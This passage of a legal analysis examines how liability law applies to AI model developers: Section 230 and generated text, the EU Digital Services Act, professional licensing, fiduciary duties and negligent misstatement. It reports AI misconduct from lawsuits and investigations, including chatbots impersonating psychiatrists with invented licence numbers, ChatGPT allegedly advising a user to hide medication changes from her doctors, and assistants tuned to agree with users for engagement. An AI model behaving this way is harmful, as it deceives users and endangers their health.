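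Supporters of coverage start with the prompt. Jess Miers, a lawyer who was then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 that the user is the source of ChatGPT's content because ChatGPT produces nothing until a user asks for something. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue that a tool that writes advertisements works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Courts have usually treated that as a sign of neutrality.

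Supporters also argue that a model only recombines what other people have written, and courts have protected software that does something similar. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit rejected a claim by Colin O'Kroley, whose name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child" in Google's preview of a web page. Google's software had joined his name to a phrase from a different case on the same page. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), locksmiths complained that search engines had turned the false addresses of fraudulent rivals into pins on a map. The D.C. Circuit protected the search engines because the fraudsters had supplied the underlying information and the software treated every business alike.

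Liability could also discourage lawful speech. An assistant gives far more answers than any staff could check. If people could sue over each one, developers would have the same reason to withhold useful help as under strict liability. The Fourth Circuit made much the same argument for reading Section 230 broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first major ruling on the statute.

Ending a weak lawsuit early matters almost as much to a company as winning it. Mike Masnick, a prominent defender of Section 230, considers early dismissal the statute's main benefit. He therefore objects to a Ninth Circuit ruling of 10 August 2026, which held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued (Techdirt's *section 230*). Even if the statute covers assistants, it may save developers less in legal costs than they would like.

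The argument from the prompt works best when the user supplies the content. Someone who pastes in a libellous letter and asks the assistant to correct the spelling is still the author of the libel. But a person who asks how to open a padlock has not supplied the explanation. The effect on speech is a good reason for Congress to give developers some protection, but it can't show that Congress already did so in 1996.

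### Why it probably doesn't

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both believe that it does not cover generated text. Cox, a former Republican congressman, said in 2023 that a service is entitled to immunity only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content, the magazine Reason reports. Wyden, a Democratic senator, opposed extending the protection to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law would not protect chatbots (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*).

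None of these comments binds a court. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades later, and Gorsuch was only asking questions in a case about YouTube's recommendations. But the statute's wording supports what they said, because "in part" is a low threshold and a developer's model composes the whole answer.

The comparison with search previews also has limits. Every word that O'Kroley complained about was already on the page. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by a lawyer who represents a man suing Google over its chatbot, argues that the recombination defence should fail if the false claim existed nowhere until the chatbot made it. It borrows Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. If rearranging words made somebody else the author, hardly anyone would be responsible for what they write. Volokh and the law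 professor Jane Bambauer think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content (Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026)).

Developers have an argument about dual-use help that they don't have about libel. A libel is unlawful in itself, whereas a correct explanation of a padlock is lawful even if someone uses it to commit theft. A developer could argue that, like Armslist's search filter, it contributed nothing to the illegality. But courts ask about material contribution to decide whether a company shares responsibility for content that came from someone else. If nobody else supplied the explanation, the developer is its creator. Baran and colleagues explain that this difference can also affect liability. Someone who contributes to another person's wrong is usually liable only if they knew about it, but for some claims, such as false advertising, a creator can be liable without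 knowing that the content was false.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to settle the matter in 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would exclude generative AI from the statute's protection (Fortune (2025)). The bill would apply whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by the service. It would not change the clause on good-faith removal. Under this broad wording, even an ordinary social network might lose its protection for a user's post because its own AI tool had translated it. Congress has not passed the bill.

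### What courts have decided

No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers an assistant's answers. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still called this an issue of first impression. The closest rulings concern Meta's tools for making advertisements.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements in which scammers impersonated him to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in northern California refused to dismiss the case. Forrest alleged that Meta's software determined how the finished advertisements looked and adjusted them to attract more responses. Meta disputed its role, and the judge thought this was a factual dispute he could not resolve without evidence.

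*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in the same court on 24 March 2026, went further. The plaintiffs had clicked on advertisements for investment groups and ended up with nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion, which describes three tools. Two select and rearrange material, mostly the advertiser's own. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. A Reuters journalist tested it by asking for an advertisement about making 10% a week, and it offered new lines about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". Chief Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

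On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned a very similar fraud. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the plaintiffs in that case complained only that Meta's algorithm had spread advertisements the scammers wrote. Together, the two rulings protect a company that promotes other people's words but not one whose software writes new ones. Most of what an assistant does is write new text, so the rulings leave its developer unprotected for most of its output.

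The ruling against Meta on Section 230 in *Bouck* only let the case proceed. Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other judges are free to disagree with him. On 11 June he dismissed the case for a reason unrelated to Section 230. The plaintiffs' argument that Meta had helped write the false statements made their claim one of securities fraud, and a federal statute bars class actions of that kind under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July on the same ground.

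*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) decided a point of law about recommendations. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Another user had made the video, but the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendation of it was TikTok's own expression and so fell outside Section 230. The judges relied on the Supreme Court's view of feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Their ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The court did not decide whether TikTok was liable for Nylah's death.

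Other courts reject this reasoning. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court held that recommendation algorithms remain protected, and warned that the opposite rule would expose platforms to practically unlimited liability for other people's content (Quinn Emanuel). The disagreement matters less for assistants than for social networks, because even under *Patterson* a developer would still have to show that somebody else wrote the assistant's answer. If choosing a video is instead treated as the company's own expression, then writing an answer surely is too.

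*Anderson* also makes it risky for a developer to combine its two best defences. It would oppose a duty to answer by saying that the model's answers are the developer's own speech, which the First Amendment protects, but it would have to say that they are somebody else's speech to use Section 230. Crowell & Moring think a company could even lose both protections. They point to *Meta v. Bonta*, an August 2026 ruling that feeds which follow a user's behaviour are not the platform's protected speech. That conclusion seems premature for assistants, because the judge was describing software that passes on users' videos, and the ruling is under appeal.

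The main 2026 ruling on a chatbot's own answers did not involve Section 230. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI systems, including that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google did not claim that any of them were true. It argued that he had failed to allege damage, publication to other people, or actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams let the case continue (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

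Her decision settles very little about AI. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to rule on that. Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Adams therefore let Starbuck rely on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, although Google pointed out that his whole case was about the chatbot's unreliability. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar falsehoods but dropped that case (Claims Journal (2026)).

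Like Google, OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 in *Walters*, a Georgia libel case that it won. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company that can win under ordinary defamation law has no reason to risk a bad ruling on the statute. As of October 2025, Character.AI had not relied on it either, in a case over a teenager's suicide. None of these companies has conceded that Section 230 doesn't apply, but they don't seem to expect it to help them much.

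A court may have to decide whether an assistant's developer is protected as a platform if the company's other defences are weaker. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photographs of them into sexual images (Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). xAI has a better argument than most developers would that the content came from the user, because whoever made the requests supplied both the photographs and the idea. But if the allegations are true, Grok still made the part of each image that is unlawful.

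### Conduits, caches and hosts in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act protects three kinds of intermediary. A conduit, such as a broadband provider, is not liable for what it transmits if it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it or change the content. A cache keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, and must delete them once it learns that the original has been taken down. A host stores material at a user's request. It is not liable for illegal material that it doesn't know about, but must act quickly to remove such material once it becomes aware of it. The Act does not require any of them to monitor everything they handle.

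An assistant's developer is a host for the files its users upload. The assistant's answers are harder to classify, because the protection for hosts covers information that users provide, and the Act's preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself.

Even so, the Commission has brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and public security (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) puts the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million.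 Most conversations need not involve a web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is therefore unclear how far the new duties apply to ordinary chat, although Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess it as a related system.

The August notice designates no other assistant in its own right. Some may still come under the Act indirectly, because the Commission has said that the Act can apply to large AI models built into a service it has already designated (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). Google Search and Bing have been designated since 2023, so the AI answers in their results would probably be covered.

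The designation adds duties but does not protect OpenAI from claims over particular answers. It also leaves open which of the three kinds of intermediary ChatGPT is, if any. OpenAI has a reasonable case for protection if ChatGPT finds a locksmith's web page and quotes it, but a much weaker one if the model explains the padlock from its training alone.

### Notice and removal for a private answer

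Notice and removal works well for a web page because somebody can report the address and the host can take the page down before more people see it. It would also work for a conversation with an assistant that a user published through a public link. But most answers have only one reader, who has already read them. The thief has no reason to report the answer, and the neighbour can't report it because he never saw it. Deleting the conversation would not bring back the tools, and it might destroy the evidence.

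Telling a company about an error is more useful when its assistant is likely to repeat it. Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after those letters. Adams held that the letters could help to prove malice if they reached people who could have corrected the problem and did nothing. An American website that ignored similar complaints about a user's post would have been safer. Goldman recounts that in *Espinha v. Elite Universe* (2025), a California court held that Section 230 protected a site that had refused to take down a user's accusations, even though the user had agreed to their removal.

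For an assistant, removing content has to mean changing future answers. The crudest way is to block a name. ChatGPT once falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been convicted in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. By late 2024 it would break off rather than write his name, which prevented the libel but also any true statement about him or anyone else called Brian Hood. More precise corrections are harder, because an assistant words its answers differently each time. European courts can already order a host to remove posts equivalent to one they have found unlawful, but only if the host does not have to make its own assessment of each post (*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, 2019). An assistant's developer would have to make such an assessment nearly every time.

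Notices would work badly for the padlock question. If the manufacturer complained that an assistant explains how to open its locks, the developer would have no error to fix, because the explanation is correct. It could comply only by withholding the explanation from everyone, including the many people with a lawful reason to ask. The manufacturer would have a commercial reason to complain, and a developer facing liability would have little reason to refuse.

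A warning about a particular user would do less damage to everyone else. If the police report that someone is planning burglaries, the developer can close that account and leave the answer available to others. The developer's own software might also detect such a user, which raises the question of whether the developer then has notice. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that it had not known what the advertisements contained because automated systems had reviewed them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to have software review them and could not use that as an excuse. Goldman criticises him for saying so little about when a machine can be said to know something.

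Whether processing alone counts as knowledge matters a great deal for assistants, because their software processes every request. If it did, a developer would have notice of each request as it arrived, and a host's protection would be of almost no use to it. The Digital Services Act deals with part of this problem by letting a host look for illegal material on its own initiative without losing its protection for that reason alone, though the host must act on what it finds.

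## The case for treating assistants as licensed professionals

A platform can often escape liability by showing that somebody else supplied the words, but a doctor or lawyer cannot, because clients come for the professional's own judgement. A doctor who works out a dose from published research, for example, is still responsible for it. Supporters of the professional model think an assistant does something similar when it uses what a person has told it to write advice for that person.

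### What a licence brings with it

A licence is permission to do work that would otherwise be illegal. Software can't pay a fine or appear at a hearing, so a person or company would have to hold the licence and take on its duties.

The developer is the obvious candidate to hold the licence, because it trains the model and can test it. A deployer that turns a general model into a clinic's symptom checker would also need to show that its own version is safe. American investment law already works roughly this way. A company that sells automated investment advice usually registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission and owes customers an adviser's duties. In January 2026 Utah let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for some long-term conditions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Utah did this by relaxing its ordinary rules, so the system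 has no medical licence.

Doctors must show the skill of a competent doctor, and courts mostly let the profession decide what counts as competent. In *Bolam v. Friern* (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. For an assistant, it is unclear which profession should set the standard. A user who asked about chest pain would want a court to compare the assistant's answer with a competent doctor's. The developer would prefer to be judged on whether it trained and tested the model as competent developers do. Under that test, the developer could win even if the answer was terrible.

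Loyalty means putting the client's interests first. This duty would bind whoever sets the model's goals. That is usually the developer, but it would be a shop if the shop tells its assistant to push expensive products. Confidentiality would bind every company that stores the conversation. Users currently have much less protection than professionals' clients. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. Human professionals must sometimes break confidentiality, such as when a patient threatens somebody and the therapist has a duty to act under *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) and later cases.

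Unlike carriers, most professionals can turn people away, although English barristers must accept any suitable case in their field. Professionals must also refuse some requests. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, but allow them to explain the legal consequences of almost any plan. The official comment distinguishes analysing doubtful conduct from recommending ways to commit a crime and get away with it. A similar rule for assistants would allow the padlock answer unless the user had revealed a plan to steal. The duty would fall on whichever company decides what the model refuses. But a lawyer can meet clients and check who they are, whereas an assistant that gives fuller answers to people who say they are nurses may be unable to verify the claim.

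A licensing board can act before anyone gets hurt, but it would have trouble choosing a penalty for a developer. Suspending ChatGPT the way a board suspends a doctor would cut off hundreds of millions of people, most of whom weren't asking for medical advice, so a ban on one kind of advice would be more practical. The company would also have to buy liability insurance, as English solicitors must, though most American states let lawyers decide for themselves.

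### Whether users are clients or readers

The main argument for professional duties is that users are in a weak position. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain why the law makes some advisers fiduciaries, who owe loyalty and care to the people relying on them. Patients lack medical training, so they give power over their bodies to someone who knows more. A contract can't specify every step of the treatment, so the law fills the gaps with broad duties. American courts sometimes impose these duties outside the recognised professions, when someone cultivates trust, claims expertise and gives advice to a person who relies on it completely.

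Many of the reasons for imposing duties on professionals also apply to assistants. Someone who has discussed her symptoms, debts and marriage with the same assistant for a year has told it more than most people tell a lawyer. She can't inspect its training, and she may not be able to tell whether it agrees with her because she is right or because agreement keeps people subscribing.

The argument supports duties to users much better than duties to third parties. A burglar who asks an assistant about padlocks is not a vulnerable client, and a duty of loyalty to him would favour answering. Professional status would therefore protect third parties mostly through the duty to refuse.

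Jane Bambauer, one of the law professors who doubt that Section 230 covers generated text, also doubts that courts should begin with professional duties. She thinks whether a duty exists will depend mainly on the relationship between user and assistant, according to *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of her 2023 essay from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications. If they are like strangers, courts will probably treat an answer like a passage in a book, and readers who act on a carelessly written book can rarely sue. She recommends that courts start by presuming AI output is like search results or mass media, but accepts that a specialised medical or legal system could one day owe the same duties as a human professional.

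In the introduction to her essay in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Bambauer concludes that the existing rules could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on the analogies courts choose. She also observes that huge numbers of people produced the careless speech on the internet, whereas a few wealthy companies will produce much of the careless AI speech. That difference weakens her comparison with search results. A search engine mostly points to pages that other people wrote, but a developer can test its own model's medical advice before release. Unlike a magazine, an assistant can also ask for the patient's age.

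The Supreme Court considered the difference between clients and readers in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe was a registered investment adviser until the SEC revoked his registration because of several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC tried to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe because federal law exempts genuine financial publications from registration. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the newsletters qualified as long as they stayed impersonal and Lowe did not develop relationships with individual clients through them.

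Stevens relied on the statute alone. Justice Byron White, writing for three justices, thought the statute did cover the newsletters but the First Amendment protected them. Under his test, an adviser who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgement in light of that client's circumstances is practising a profession, and the state may require a licence.

State courts have used much the same test for legal advice. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey sell *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, because it gave no advice to any particular reader. Courts have been less lenient with software that tailors its output. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a website owner had practised law without a licence, because his program chose legal exemptions to fit each customer's bankruptcy papers.

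An assistant gives both general information and personal advice. Its explanation of how a padlock works is much like a page of Dacey's book, since it doesn't depend on who is asking. California licenses locksmiths, but anyone there can publish instructions for opening a lock. If someone uploads her payslips and loan agreements and asks which debt to pay first, the answer fits White's description of professional advice quite well. Like most people who consult a lawyer, she makes the final decision herself, so a developer could not easily cite that as a reason to treat the answer differently.

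The developer's better argument is that a conversation can move from general information to personal advice with one question, so neither the company nor the user could know in advance which rules would apply. That is a good reason not to license a general assistant as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a duty of care once the advice has plainly become personal.

### Bans on posing as a professional

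Most laws that apply professional rules to assistants are meant to keep them out of the professions. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) became law on 11 October 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It extends existing rules against falsely implying that one holds a health care licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that these rules apply to companies that develop or deploy AI with misleading terms in its "advertising or functionality". By December 2025, the Medical Board of California was planning to help create an enforcement code for the law, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2025). A model that calls itself a doctor would violate the law, but one that explains a diagnosis without claiming a licence probably would not.

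*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois lets licensed therapists use AI for office work but forbids companies to offer therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

New York considered a much broader ban in Senate Bill 7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The original text would have barred chatbot owners from letting their chatbots give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The ban covered professions from medicine and law to architecture. Injured people could have sued, and owners could not have escaped liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine.

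Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the New York bill would leave courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. In *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026), Yolin thought the bill might increase lawsuits against deployers more than it reduced unlicensed practice. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), written by its AI committee, backed the bill but asked legislators to address one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at risk. The committee was asking for a narrower ban, even though lawyers have an obvious interest in limiting competition from software.

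In May 2026 the New York State Senate narrowed the bill in a different way. Under the amended text, an operator would break the law only by knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, but the bill would no longer give injured people a right to sue. An operator would not be liable if the user deliberately got around its safeguards.

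The bill has not passed. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists its last action as a referral to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that the legislature adjourned in the first week of that month. The two-year session ends with 2026, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

Both versions exempt developers that license their technology to the business running the chatbot. Suppose a clinic builds its chat service on another company's model, and the service tells patients that it is a nurse. The clinic could be liable but the developer could not, even if the developer was better able to train the model never to claim a licence. The exemption makes sense if the clinic instructed the model to play a nurse, but it applies regardless of who caused the problem. OpenAI would be responsible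 for ChatGPT, which it operates itself. California's law, by contrast, covers both developers and deployers.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, relies on the state's existing medical licensing law. It concerns Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. One character, Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" and had about 45,500 interactions by mid-April. When a state investigator told Emilie that he felt sad and empty, the chatbot mentioned depression, said it could assess whether medication might help, and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The state wants a court order to stop the company from practising medicine, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt to get one.

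The company replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat has a prominent disclaimer. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) suggests that this defence may be hard to sustain because Emilie's claims were so specific. It also points out that users can create characters themselves, which complicates the company's responsibility. If a user wrote Emilie's description but the company's model invented the licence number, the company would face much the same difficulty as Meta did in *Bouck*. There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

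Other services have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA in which popular companion and role-playing chatbots on five sites gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. In some tests the reporter had to write a description to create the doctor, so the chatbot was playing a part the user had asked for. Deception is less likely in those conversations, though a user who is ill or confused may forget that the exchange began as role-play.

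### Lawsuits over medical advice

Users and their families have also begun to argue unlicensed practice in claims against OpenAI. Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued in California that October. They allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that they also allege ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors.

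CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a similar suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Law360 reports that the Florida pastor who had the embolism is also suing in California, alleging that ChatGPT often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance. None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on whether an assistant can practise medicine.

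If the allegations are true, Wan received advice as personal as most prescriptions. But unlicensed practice does not always prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical licence. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not evidence of negligence, because it had not caused the injury unless the treatment was unskilled. The legislature later changed that rule for medicine, so unlicensed practice that causes an injury now counts as initial evidence of negligence in New York. Families will still have to prove that the advice caused the harm, wherever they sue.

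### Fiduciary duties for developers

A fiduciary rule would let an assistant give personal advice but restrict how the developer uses its power over the user. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers can owe fiduciary duties without belonging to a recognised profession. The developer must have power over the user's interests and must have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in those interests, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Power alone isn't enough, since employers have it over their staff without owing them fiduciary duties on that basis. Lange finds such an undertaking in the design of assistants that express concern for users and invite their trust, even if the terms of service disclaim it.

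In Lange's theory, a developer either is a fiduciary or isn't, but the strength of its undertaking depends on the assistant's purpose, how much personal disclosure it invites and how long people are meant to use it. A companion chatbot would clearly qualify. Lange thinks a general assistant also qualifies if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and trusts it with personal information. A stronger undertaking makes the duties more demanding without adding new ones.

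Lange describes four duties for developers. Loyalty forbids a developer from sacrificing users' welfare for engagement or revenue. Care requires competent judgement and an active effort to find harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. Good faith limits the reasons for which a developer may change a model that people rely on. Candour requires the developer to tell users about important changes, preferably in advance.

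The duty of loyalty would have the most radical effect. A trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under such a conflict of interest. Lange says the same of a developer that tunes its model to keep people subscribing. The developer should remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it should shield decisions about the model from commercial pressure, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the model's behaviour. If neither works, it must stop the activity. Training a model on signals that users actually benefited creates no conflict.

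Jack Balkin, a law professor, had earlier proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries". In 2019 Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a business which profits from holding users' attention can't easily be loyal to both users and shareholders. They also feared that the fiduciary label would replace stronger regulation. In response, Lange limits the theory to long-term use of assistants and offers it as a guide to how developers should organise themselves, not as a ground for lawsuits. These limits make the theory easier to defend but much less useful to an injured person.

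The theory also gives little guidance on dual-use help, because Lange deals only with the relationship between developer and user. Someone who asks one question about a padlock and never returns would probably fall outside it. The duty to look for hidden harm might lead a developer to monitor conversations more closely, which could reveal a user planning a burglary. Lange acknowledges that such monitoring gives the developer more power over users.

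### Licences for engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to meet technical and ethical standards written by their own profession, and tribunals of their peers could end their careers for malpractice. Her main example is the rush to produce AI tools for COVID-19 in 2020. Companies and researchers made hundreds of these tools, some in under four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how they were trained and tested, and concluded that none was ready for real patients. Sharma thinks a licensed engineer would be better able to refuse an order to release such a product.

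Bryan Choi, also a law professor, is more interested in what standard a court should apply after something goes wrong. His *AI Malpractice* (2024) asks whether judges should treat AI developers like doctors in negligence cases. In her Jotwell review of the article, Rebecca Crootof explains that under ordinary negligence a jury decides what was reasonable, while under a professional standard the profession's customs largely determine it.

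An ordinary negligence claim can succeed even if everyone in the industry took the same risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though most other tugs didn't have them either. Under a professional standard, as Crootof observes, OpenAI could plausibly defend itself by arguing that it does more than most similar companies to prevent harm. Calling developers professionals might therefore make them harder to sue, which most supporters of the professional model probably don't want.

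Choi would use the professional standard only where the work is uncertain enough to need discretion, even good work will cause some serious harm, and society needs the service anyway. He thought AI development met the first two conditions but that AI was not yet an essential service, so he preferred strict liability for the time being. His judgment on the third condition already looks dated because AI is now so heavily used, though heavy use doesn't prove that people couldn't manage without it.

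Sharma answers that young fields without agreed standards are the ones that most need to become professions. Earlier attempts to license software engineers in the United States are not encouraging. A national licensing exam began in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it by the time the organisers announced its end, and they last held it in 2019. A compulsory licence would solve the lack of interest, but it would still be hard to say whose decision led to a particular answer, because hundreds of people may shape one model. Sharma acknowledges that compulsory licensing could also let established engineers keep competitors out.

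### Licensing rules after *Chiles v. Salazar*

Rules about advice also restrict speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. It still allowed states to regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, but left unclear whether treatment that consists only of talking counts as conduct or speech.

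*Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, concerned Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who works with clients only by talking. State law forbade counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing a gender transition. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint when applied to her conversations. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that calling the conversations treatment made them conduct rather than speech. The Court held that the lower courts should have reviewed the law much more strictly, and sent the case back for them to do so.

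Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed because Colorado had taken one side in a debate. She wrote that a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that talk therapy is medical care, which states have long regulated, and that the ruling threatened their power to protect patients from harmful treatment delivered through speech.

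Kagan's distinction matters for assistants because most licensing rules don't favour a viewpoint. New York's amended bill would forbid a chatbot from posing as a psychiatrist, regardless of what it said about depression. A ban on falsely claiming to hold a licence is also fairly easy to defend, since states can punish misleading commercial speech. New York's original bill was more vulnerable because it restricted the advice itself, and the state bans on AI therapy may have the same weakness. A law that let assistants recommend vaccines but not question them would have the same problem as Colorado's law.

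States can argue that a licensing rule controls who may give advice, not the content of the advice. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), six months before *Chiles*, the Second Circuit accepted much of this argument. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation, wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to debtors facing lawsuits. The judges agreed that New York's licensing rule restricted the trainees' speech, but treated it as content-neutral and applied only intermediate scrutiny. *Chiles* doesn't directly reject that reasoning, because it concerned a licensed counsellor and a rule that favoured one view, but it makes it harder for a state to argue that personal advice is merely conduct. Malpractice claims are probably safer than a general ban on advice, since the claimant has to prove that careless advice caused an injury.

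### Liability without a licence

English law can make someone liable for careless advice even if they don't belong to a profession. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client, Easipower, could pay its bills. Easipower's bank gave a favourable reference, Easipower failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords said that a person who assumes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. A claim for breach of this duty, known as negligent misstatement, can cover purely financial loss.

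The agency still lost because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A developer's warning that answers may contain errors could have a similar effect, but English courts do not accept every disclaimer. In *Smith v. Eric Bush* (1989), the House of Lords did not let a surveyor use one against the buyer of a modest house, because it was unreasonable to make her bear the loss. She had paid for the valuation, and the surveyor knew that she would probably rely on it. A developer that offers a free assistant for every subject has a stronger argument for enforcing its disclaimer than the surveyor had, but that argument weakens if the developer advertises the assistant as a source of financial or medical advice.

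Courts also consider whether the adviser knew what the advice was for. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had used the accounts to plan a takeover. An assistant often has more information about purpose than those auditors had, because users explain what they plan to do. It is unclear whether that information counts as the developer's knowledge, and the same difficulty arises with notice to a platform.

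A Canadian tribunal has applied a closely related rule, negligent misrepresentation, to a chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

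In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, among other things, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

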